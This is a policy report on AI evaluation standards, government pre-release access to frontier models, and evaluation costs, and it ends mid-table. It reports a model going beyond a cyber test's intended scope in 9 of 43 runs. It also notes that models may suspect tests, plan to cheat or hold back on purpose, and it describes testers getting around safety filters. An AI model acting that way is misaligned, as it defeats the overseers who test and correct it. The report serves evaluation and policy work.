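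NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, develops it into a "zero draft" and revises the draft after public comment. It then submits the draft to a standards organisation, which may change it or decline to take it up. Comments come by email, through listening sessions hosted by outside groups, from a working group of federal agencies, and from NIST's AI consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. The consortium dates from the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST reorganised it in May 2026. The consortium can influence a zero draft but has no vote on the eventual standard.

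NIST offered four topics and chose two for the pilot. One is public documentation of models and datasets. NIST released a first draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The other is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST published an outline in July 2025 and still had only an outline a year later. It is too early to say whether the project saves time, because any saving would have to come during the formal procedure, which neither text had reached by then.

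The TEVV draft will also do less to make results comparable than its subject suggests. NIST plans a general framework of concepts, objectives and constraints that "will not focus on specific TEVV methods". A vendor could probably follow such a framework and still advertise a score of 73% without error bars. Leaving out methods may be sensible, because NIST adjusted the scope of both drafts to avoid overlap with existing standards projects, some of which cover methods. But the error-bar rule will have to become a standard some other way.

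### Evaluation in federal purchasing

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the US government, signed a memorandum of understanding with NIST's center (then called CAISI) in 2026. NIST says the agreement supports evaluating AI during procurement for USAi, GSA's platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models.

GSA could require error bars in its contracts, and the requirement would bind vendors as soon as they signed. Few companies would refuse a customer of that size. Vendors might then report the same figures to everyone, so a purchasing rule can spread without a law. But GSA can also drop the requirement from the next contract without consulting anyone affected. The memorandum only brings the center's expertise into the process. The center cannot stop a purchase, so GSA decides what to do about a bad result.

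### The international committee

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which comment or vote on texts as they go from working draft to committee draft to draft international standard.

By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. According to NIST's plan for AI standards, quoted in Lane's *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), relatively few of SC 42's projects have been about measurement, and none addressed how to measure the effects of deployed AI on society.

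The main documents on testing are:

- ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, on measuring how well a system sorts items into categories. The committee is preparing a successor that also covers predicting quantities, grouping similar items and making recommendations.
- ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating systems that process language. It will define evaluation methods and explain how to choose among them and interpret the results. Members were commenting on a committee draft in December 2025, and the text was still in development in July 2026.
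- ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It had reached the stage of a draft international standard by December 2025.
- The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, which SC 42 is writing with a committee on software testing. Two parts cover red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

NIST contributes to most of these. It also contributes to a project on assessing reliability, which the Princeton researchers thought NIST's own draft guideline neglected. The error-bar rule would fit best in 23282 or the 42119 series. The document on classification was finished years ago, probably because researchers had agreed for decades on how to count a classifier's mistakes. They have no such agreement about agents, and none of the projects on NIST's list is specifically about them.

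### What the International Network agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works much faster than SC 42. Its members met industry and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025, and on 13 February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says this preliminary consensus reflects many of the center's efforts, including its draft guideline on benchmarks. The fuller guidance described earlier followed in July.

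The network could move quickly because it has only ten members, all of them government bodies, and the result is not binding. It also worked from a text that one member had largely written, and the list came out more than six weeks before public comment on that text closed. NIST has said that it wants its work in the network to reflect American values as well as good measurement, so other members have some reason to check whose practices they are adopting. A shared test of political bias would raise this concern, though advice to record the model version does not.

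The network has also tested methods in joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, invented facts in answers about a given text, and performance in several languages. Singapore led the second, which covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Testers gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 translated prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Human markers and a language model judged the answers, and they disagreed often enough that the testers advised against relying on the language model alone. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents on tasks involving fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber attacks.

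These exercises showed that a translated prompt is not quite the same test item as the original, a problem that the writers of a standard could easily miss. If a model refuses fewer harmful requests in Telugu than in English, its safeguards may be weaker in Telugu, or the translator may have made the requests sound more innocent. A standard that required everyone to use the same prompts would not settle which explanation was correct.

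### How one European standard got through

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It states them in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these standards in a joint committee called JTC 21.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards: risk management, dataset quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements). Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but don't draft the standards. They review each finished standard, and if it matches the law, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official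 Journal. After that, if authorities think a company following the standard has broken the requirements it covers, they have to prove it.

Only the standard on quality management, EN 18286, is known to have completed this process so far:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, a year before the Act becomes law |
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens, for 12 weeks |
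| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The reference in the Official Journal gives it legal effect |

The first dates come from Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the vote from iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, and the last two dates from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The enquiry opened after 29 of the 41 months had passed. The public consultation, vote and legal review together took less than a year, so shortening them could not have saved most of the time.

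The drafting period is long partly because the Commission found that the goals and definitions in an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match what the Act requires of a quality management system. SC 42 had published this management standard in 2023. International standards for test methods may have the same problem, since a document that helps companies run themselves well may not be precise enough for a court.

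EN 18286 also contains little about measurement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for companies to manage governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The Act's article on quality management requires a company to have test procedures, but even excellent procedures don't ensure that the test itself is good.

### The other drafts

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry could then be addressed only in the next version. The table gives the latest known stage of each main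 document.

| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In enquiry since 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development, July 2026 |
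| Accuracy of language systems | ISO/IEC 23282 | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Dataset quality | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

The risk management standard will miss the target. Work on it began in April 2024, and by December 2025 the drafters were going through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives a planned publication date of 30 March 2027. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the dates of the German enquiry, and the German standards body sells the draft on the same page from €173.40.

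Accuracy and robustness, the areas closest to test methods, have had a more confusing history. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the committee expected in December 2025 to open an enquiry by 11 February on a draft covering both. The draft was to be the second part of a series on trustworthiness, but by July the series had three parts, none about accuracy or robustness. Portail Qualité lists only the major documents, so the committee may have moved the material elsewhere instead of dropping it.

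The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. An EU programme called StandICT has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts on digital standards, but the average of less than €8,000 each would not pay a specialist for many months of drafting. The Commission has also begun checking drafts before the public enquiry as well as after publication, which can prevent a much more expensive failure at the end. The Commission found enough problems in the cybersecurity draft that the drafters had to rewrite it comprehensively.

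### The law moved its deadlines

Most requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU passed an amending law that postponed them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

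The Commission originally proposed to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law sets fixed dates, so another late draft will not by itself postpone the rules. If CEN and CENELEC publish the risk management standard on 30 March 2027 and the Commission needs three months to give it legal effect, as it did for EN 18286, companies will have only about five months to put it into practice.

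Without a harmonised standard, a manufacturer can lose the option of assessing its own product, as well as legal certainty. Some product laws offer this option to manufacturers that follow harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may use it only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the technical requirements from risk management to cybersecurity. EN 18286 covers none of these requirements because it deals with quality management, which is in a different section of the Act. If even one of the necessary standards were still a draft and the Commission had issued no substitute, the manufacturer would need an outside assessor.

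### A code instead of a standard

None of these drafts is about general-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. For these, the EU uses a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in under a year and finished in July 2025. By signing it, developers of the most capable models agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations of serious risks. They must try to bring out a model's full abilities, so that a weak prompt doesn't hide a dangerous ability, and give their evaluators enough time, staff and computing power. The evaluations must also be valid and reproducible. Developers are generally expected to involve outside evaluators.

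The code does not specify which benchmark to run or how wide an error bar may be. The term "state-of-the-art" lets the requirement keep up with the science without a new vote, but it also lets developers argue about what the state of the art is. The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, which gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity. A company that signs the code may rely on it to show the AI Office how it complies, but the code does not create that presumption, as the European Union notes in the same amending law.

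### Too early or too late

People involved in this work disagree about whether AI testing is ready for standards. Adam Leon Smith writes that the EU is asking for standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art". NIST's position is somewhat inconsistent. In January 2026 it said that consistent evaluation practices were only beginning to emerge, but its March 2026 presentation lists testing methods and metrics among the topics that are urgent and ready for standardisation. The presentation places datasets for testing one level lower, among topics that need more scientific work.

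The results of government tests give the best evidence for waiting to turn test methods into standards. UK AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 35 times longer in the 41 months the EU needed for its first standard. A standard that required developers to test on UK AISI's Zero Energy network, which GPT-6.2 Astra beat in every run, would have been nearly useless for comparing the best models by the time it took effect.

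CMS, an international law firm, reports that some of the people drafting the European standards thought the emergency measures to speed up the work were likely to seriously harm standardisation. Critics said that a smaller drafting circle would weaken consensus, while supporters replied that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. People can still object during the enquiry, but if a draft skips the vote, the drafters can publish it before fixing the faults that people found. There was already a dispute about who gets heard. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* is part of an inquiry that followed a complaint about how the Commission oversees AI standards.

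The EU passed its AI Act before the supporting standards were ready, so companies have had to prepare without knowing what authorities would accept. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, when none of the requested standards was finished. The EU concluded that the delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The delays also affect the public, since someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original timetable promised.

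The postponement will also have effects after December 2027. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The extra 16 months therefore increase the number of systems that may never have to comply. This matters more for a system that an employer installs and leaves unchanged for ten years than for software that changes every few months.

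The arguments for standardising now and for waiting are both good, but they mostly apply to different kinds of standards. There is little reason to delay standardising lasting advice, such as reporting the uncertainty of a score. A particular set of tasks or a pass mark can go out of date within months, so it belongs in a document that a public body can revise quickly.

European drafters seem to have found the first kind easier to finish, though their finished work is more about management than measurement. According to DIN, even the risk management draft doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk and instead requires each provider to set its own criteria. Two makers of hiring software could both follow the standard while one tolerates ten times as many wrongful rejections as the other. That might be unavoidable in a standard for every industry, but most people would expect a safety standard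 to specify how much risk is acceptable.

### Do AI standards have any effect?

Neither side can cite a study of what AI standards have achieved. In January 2026, NIST published a report it had commissioned from Julia Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, on how such a study might work. Lane found very little research on whether standards of any kind meet their goals, and even less on standards for new technologies. One reason she gives is that people often treat publishing a standard as the goal.

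Her method starts with a theory of change, an explicit account of how the standard is supposed to lead to a benefit. For the error-bar rule, it might go like this:

1. Experts contribute their time and existing research (inputs).
2. A committee drafts the rule and votes on it (activities).
3. The committee publishes a standard (output).
4. Vendors report error bars, and hospitals stop paying for leads that are only luck (outcomes).
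5. Fewer dangerous drug combinations reach patients (goal).

An evaluator collects data at each step, preferably starting before the standard exists. If the benefit does not appear, the evaluator can use the data to find which step failed. For example, vendors may not have adopted the rule, or they may have adopted it but hospitals ignored the error bars.

The evaluator also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Suppose dangerous drug combinations fall from 50 to 30 per 100,000 prescriptions at hospitals whose vendors follow the standard, and from 46 to 34 at other hospitals (all invented figures). A before-and-after comparison at the first group would put the standard's effect at a drop of 20. But the other hospitals improved by 12 without the standard, so a better estimate is 8. Economists call this method difference in differences.

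Even the 8 could be wrong, because well-run hospitals may be more likely to choose vendors that adopt a voluntary standard and also more likely to improve for other reasons. Lane discusses this problem of self-selection and warns that a result from one industry may not hold in another. She also notes that adoption is hard to measure, and suggests counting purchases, downloads and citations, surveying possible users, and checking whether published work follows the standard.

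Nobody had applied the method to AI standards, or to standards more generally, when Lane wrote. She also assumes part of the answer when she writes that standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust". An evaluation should be able to find that a standard did nothing or made things worse. Elsewhere Lane acknowledges that standards can make things worse, since governments can use them to keep foreign products out.

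Time and money are further obstacles. Lane cites research on agricultural investments, which most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off. An AI standard might be on its third edition by then, though she thinks results could appear sooner because AI develops so quickly. As an example of the cost, she mentions a proposed national programme of AI research resources, whose planners wanted to spend $5 million a year on outside evaluation, a little over 1% of the programme's proposed budget.

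The EU's new timetable offers an unusual chance to try this. The requirements start for hiring software and similar systems eight months before they start for AI in regulated products, so researchers could compare how the two groups change during those months. The comparison would be rough, because the groups differ in many other ways and some companies will prepare early. It would also need figures on error rates and testing practices from before December 2027, which leaves about a year to start collecting them.

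## How government evaluators get access to unreleased models

Before a model is released, only its developer has it, so government evaluators depend on the access the developer gives them. That access can range from the chat window the public will use to a copy of the model itself, and it limits what the evaluators can measure.

### Levels of access

| Access | What evaluators can do | What this lets them measure |
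|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts and read replies, with safeguards on | What an ordinary user would get, and how much work it takes to get past the safeguards |
| Interface with safeguards off | Send the same prompts without the developer's filters | What the model can do |
| Internal reasoning | Read the text a model writes before it answers | Whether the model suspects a test, plans to cheat or holds back on purpose |
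| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Run, inspect and retrain a copy | What a thief could do with the model, and what happens inside it |
| Company documents | Read training records and internal test results | Whether test questions were in the training data, and whether the company's own tests were sound |

An evaluator may need several of these kinds of access at once. For example, an evaluator who has the model's weights but not its training records can run any test, but can't be sure that the test questions weren't in the training data.

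Testers often call the first level "black-box" access, access to the weights "white-box", and anything in between "grey-box". RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from a London defence think tank, recommends that developers, evaluators and governments all adopt these terms. That would help, but "safeguards off" would still be ambiguous, because a developer can switch off the filters around a model and leave in place the refusals it learned in training. To find out what the model can do at its best, an evaluator would also need a version without those refusals.

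The earlier break-in test example can show how much safeguards matter. With safeguards off, the model reached the target in 12 of 40 simulated networks, or 30%. If the developer's filter would have stopped it in 10 of those 12 (the figures are invented), the same model would score 2 out of 40, or 5%, with safeguards on. The testers then spend a day finding a way around the filter, and the model scores 11 out of 40, or 27.5%.

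All three results are correct. A careless attacker would get the 5%, and a patient one would get something closer to the 27.5%. The 30% matters if someone steals the model or if the developer removes the filter for trusted customers. An evaluator with only the public interface and no time to attack the filter would see the 5% and couldn't tell whether the model was bad at hacking or the filter was effective. If the developer later relaxed the filter, the risk could rise sixfold even though the model hadn't changed.

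UK AISI had the second level of access in the July 2026 tests that led to its incident report. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). We can't infer from this rate how often a public model with its safeguards on would do the same.

### The agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, as the US center was then called, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The memorandums of understanding gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Wccftech quotes the phrase "major new models", which leaves open what counts as major.

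On 5 May 2026 the center, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover research as well as testing before and after release, and the pre-release tests can involve models with reduced safeguards, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memorandums.

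The UK's arrangements date from a voluntary agreement at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In 2024, a committee of MPs raised concerns about reports that the institute could not get some developers' models before release, according to Computer Weekly. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that by July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, had told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core frontier models before deployment.

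Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes the "deep system access" that developers gave the UK and US bodies in 2025, which went well beyond what ordinary users get. CyberScoop reports that government researchers used their access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

Less is public about the terms of access, including how long evaluators get. UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November took four days. That is enough time for a cyber range where a typical run takes 15 hours, especially if several runs go in parallel, but it would be far too short to study whether beginners can learn laboratory work from a model. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 provides for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, according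 to Newsday (2026).

That order describes the process as voluntary and rules out a "licensing regime". But later that month the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of new models, and the company's executives said no voluntary framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. A company that wants to stay on good terms with its government may not feel free to refuse such a request.

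The US government also keeps much of the procedure confidential. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models and would share the details only with companies that might take part. The threshold for deciding which models the framework covers is classified, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. There are good reasons to protect trade secrets and attack methods. It is harder to justify withholding how many days a test lasts or what level of access the testers have, since outsiders need this information to judge what a clean result means.

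CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Signal and Syntax, but NIST lists far fewer published ones. Most of the recent published evaluations cover Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In June, Gizmodo reported doubts about whether CAISI could keep sharing its findings with the public. CAISI has since published results on Chinese models, so the doubts apply mainly to results on American ones.

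### The interruption of September and October 2026

In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a sign that the UK institute's access could depend on US decisions. The British government lobbied for an exemption, but a source quoted by the Telegraph said there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The US later lifted the restrictions, and the institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July.

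On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not get access, the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to expand access. The problem seemed limited to Anthropic at that point, because the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model around the same time, as Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

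On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

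The official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before its allies received the models. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the official also noted that the developers were American and described the US review as standing policy for new frontier models. The UK's test of Astra could be consistent with that policy if the US had finished its own review first, but nobody has said publicly whether it had. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

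On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters asked the White House and both companies about this and got no immediate response, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The best first-hand account is *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement Narayan (2026) gave to Parliament the next day. He wrote that the UK had spent weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon. This supports the story that access had been in danger, but Narayan mentions neither the White House request nor its withdrawal. The request reportedly concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the only model he names is Google's. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra is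 better evidence that the institute could again get OpenAI's models before release, but it doesn't establish whether the same was true of Anthropic's.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have been longer. Nobody has published the date of the request, and if the same policy kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, at least 40 days passed between that model's launch and the reported reversal.

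The effect on measurement depends on what the institute could do in the meantime. Once a company has released a model to the public, testers can use it as any customer can, but only with the safeguards on. In the break-in example, that meant seeing 5% instead of 30%. If testers get fuller access later, they can fill in the missing results, but it will be too late to warn the developer or the government before the release.

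The reports also suggest that the developers' goodwill was not the main problem, since they had shared models with the institute for years and the US government asked them to stop. A measurement programme that relies on voluntary access therefore needs the goodwill of both the companies and the US government, neither of which the UK controls.

### What the law allows

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when the government's assessment of a model differs from their own.

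The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office, much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can request documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

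These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the main duties on developers of general-purpose models. It is unclear whether the AI Office has yet used them to test a model.

The Act applies to models on the EU market and generally exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed there. The AI Office's power therefore does not include a general right to test models before release, though developers have voluntarily given UK AISI that access. The power would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to US organisations.

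### Proposals for mandatory testing

The Commons committee wants the British government to close all ten gaps. It calls for powers of access, evidence of safety before release, a power to restrict or halt deployment, and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

Ministers have been less definite. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October 2026, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not announce compulsory testing. While the institute still had its old name, the government said it would put it on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It has not fulfilled that promise. Even that plan aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary role, and a statutory footing alone would not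 give it access to unreleased models.

According to Jones, a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict possible precursors. The ban would do little to help the UK institute test models, because the developers it most needs access to mostly build their models elsewhere.

In May 2026, the US administration considered requiring Pentagon safety tests for models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials preferred to give the government first access to new models without the power to block them. The June order is closer to this second idea. On 9 October, the president's AI task force said that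 developers must report security incidents, but this does not require them to submit models for testing.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

One argument for voluntary access is speed. The UK institute had results on GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of testing it, while a formal demand can lead to correspondence about what the law covers and whether the request is proportionate. A law could limit these delays by setting deadlines. Voluntary access is also fast only when the company wants it to be, as the institute learned in 2024.

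Candour is harder to secure by law. An engineer who wants the testers to succeed can tell them which part of a filter is weakest, but one who is answering a legal demand may supply only what it lists. The vulnerabilities that government researchers found in 2025 are good evidence of what cooperation can achieve. But developers can have legal duties on some matters and still cooperate voluntarily on others. Bank supervisors, for instance, can demand banks' records but also hold regular informal talks with them. In the EU, the AI Office can similarly open a structured dialogue with a developer before it requests access.

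Supporters of compulsory access can argue that it would cover more developers, because a voluntary scheme leaves out any that decline to join. The US review that the White House discussed in August applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It therefore excludes open-weight models, whose releases are the hardest to undo because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A compulsory scheme could include open-weight models from domestic developers, but it would still have trouble with Chinese ones, which the US and UK usually test only after release.

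A law would also make testing more continuous, since a developer could not end it by changing its mind. It would have helped less in September, when the White House was asking Anthropic not to hand over a model. If British law had required the company to hand it over, Anthropic could have satisfied both governments by keeping the model out of Britain. The Commons committee acknowledges that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

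The strongest reason to legally require access may be that it would make evaluators more independent. An evaluator that relies on a developer's permission to test its next model has a motive to soften its findings about the last one. On 4 August, UK AISI published an unflattering account of what Mythos 5 had done in its tests, and four weeks later Anthropic released the next Mythos model without giving it to the institute. Nothing public suggests that this was retaliation. The White House request is a more likely explanation, and Anthropic published its own critical assessment of Mythos 5 in October, alongside an independent report. But outsiders have to infer the reason from press reports, and a legal right of access would make suspicions of retaliation much less plausible.

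A legal power of access would also require staff who can use it. In his October speech, Narayan noted that Britain's early laws to protect child workers achieved little until the state created factory inspectors in 1833. Today the UK has more than 100 technical specialists at the institute, but the institute has no legal right to access unreleased models.

One modest reform would keep early testing voluntary but require any company that sells a frontier model in the UK to give the institute access, by the day of release, to a version without safeguards. Developers could still share models earlier and talk to the testers informally, but the institute would be guaranteed access by release even if those arrangements broke down. Some companies might respond by releasing models later in the UK or not at all.

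## What effective evaluation costs, and what governments have spent

An institute with full access to a model still needs money for staff to design tests and computing to run them. The US center that tests advanced AI, called CAISSI since autumn 2026, has about $10 million a year. UK AISI has about eight times as much. Whether either sum is enough depends on what a good test costs and how soon evaluators have to replace it.

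### Specialists and their pay

In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which covers the year that began in October 2026, NIST asks Congress for 34 new posts to expand the center. Of these, 31 pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. The new posts include five AI evaluation scientists, two senior cyber offense specialists and two physical scientists. Only one is for an "AI Standards Architect", so nearly all the new staff would test and study models rather than turn methods into standards.

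These are good salaries for government scientists, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more and often give them shares. Developers want the same people because someone who can get past a model's safeguards can also help strengthen them. Public bodies can still recruit. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI. It can also offer recruits early access to models from several rival companies, which no single developer can.

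Of the extra $16.1 million that NIST wants for the center, less than a quarter ($3.7 million) would go on salaries in the first year, when NIST expects some posts to be empty. Benefits would take $1.4 million, research contracts $3.0 million, other outside services $2.1 million, communications and utilities $1.9 million, and equipment $1.8 million.

### Questions, participants and secure computers

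Some of the outside spending has to go to experts who write test questions. If each of DualChem's 600 chemistry questions took ten hours of expert time at $100 an hour (invented figures), writing the questions would cost $600,000 before any model was tested.

Studies with human participants can cost more still. Suppose 20% of beginners can complete a laboratory procedure with only the internet, and testers want to know whether a model raises this to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is about

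7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Here that is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or 290 people per group. If each participant costs $2,000 in payment, supervision and laboratory time (also invented), the study costs $1.16 million, more than a tenth of the US center's annual budget.

Detecting a rise from 20% to 54% would take only 28 people per group and cost about $112,000. Showing that a model helps beginners a lot is therefore fairly cheap, but a government that wants reassurance about a model has to pay for a more expensive study that can rule out even a small amount of help.

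Secure computing is another cost, and the real-time monitoring that UK AISI adopted after its July 2026 incident has probably raised it.

Evaluators also have to pay for this work repeatedly. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and already needs another to measure progress among the best models.

### Scores that rise with the computing budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, partly to save money. In early July 2026, UK AISI warned that these limits can hide much of what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

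AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the research behind the warning. AISI raised the token budget and recorded how many tasks the models solved at each level. About 8% of its short cyber tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated company network, with a budget under 30 million tokens.

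AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Testing them only with the smaller budget would therefore have put their time horizon at about a seventh of what they achieved with the larger one.

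A fixed limit has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. When a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent's most token-efficient successful run uses roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, making the model appear to lack the skill to complete them. In cyber tests, the longest tasks are also among the most worrying, since a complete attack on a company takes much longer than a single puzzle.

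The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. A government that relied on tests with small token budgets could overestimate how much time it has to prepare.

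### Where extra computing doesn't help

The effect is much weaker in some fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind part of the July briefing, compares typical published budgets with much larger ones. The table shows the average gain across six models. Where typical budgets vary, it lists the highest typical budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
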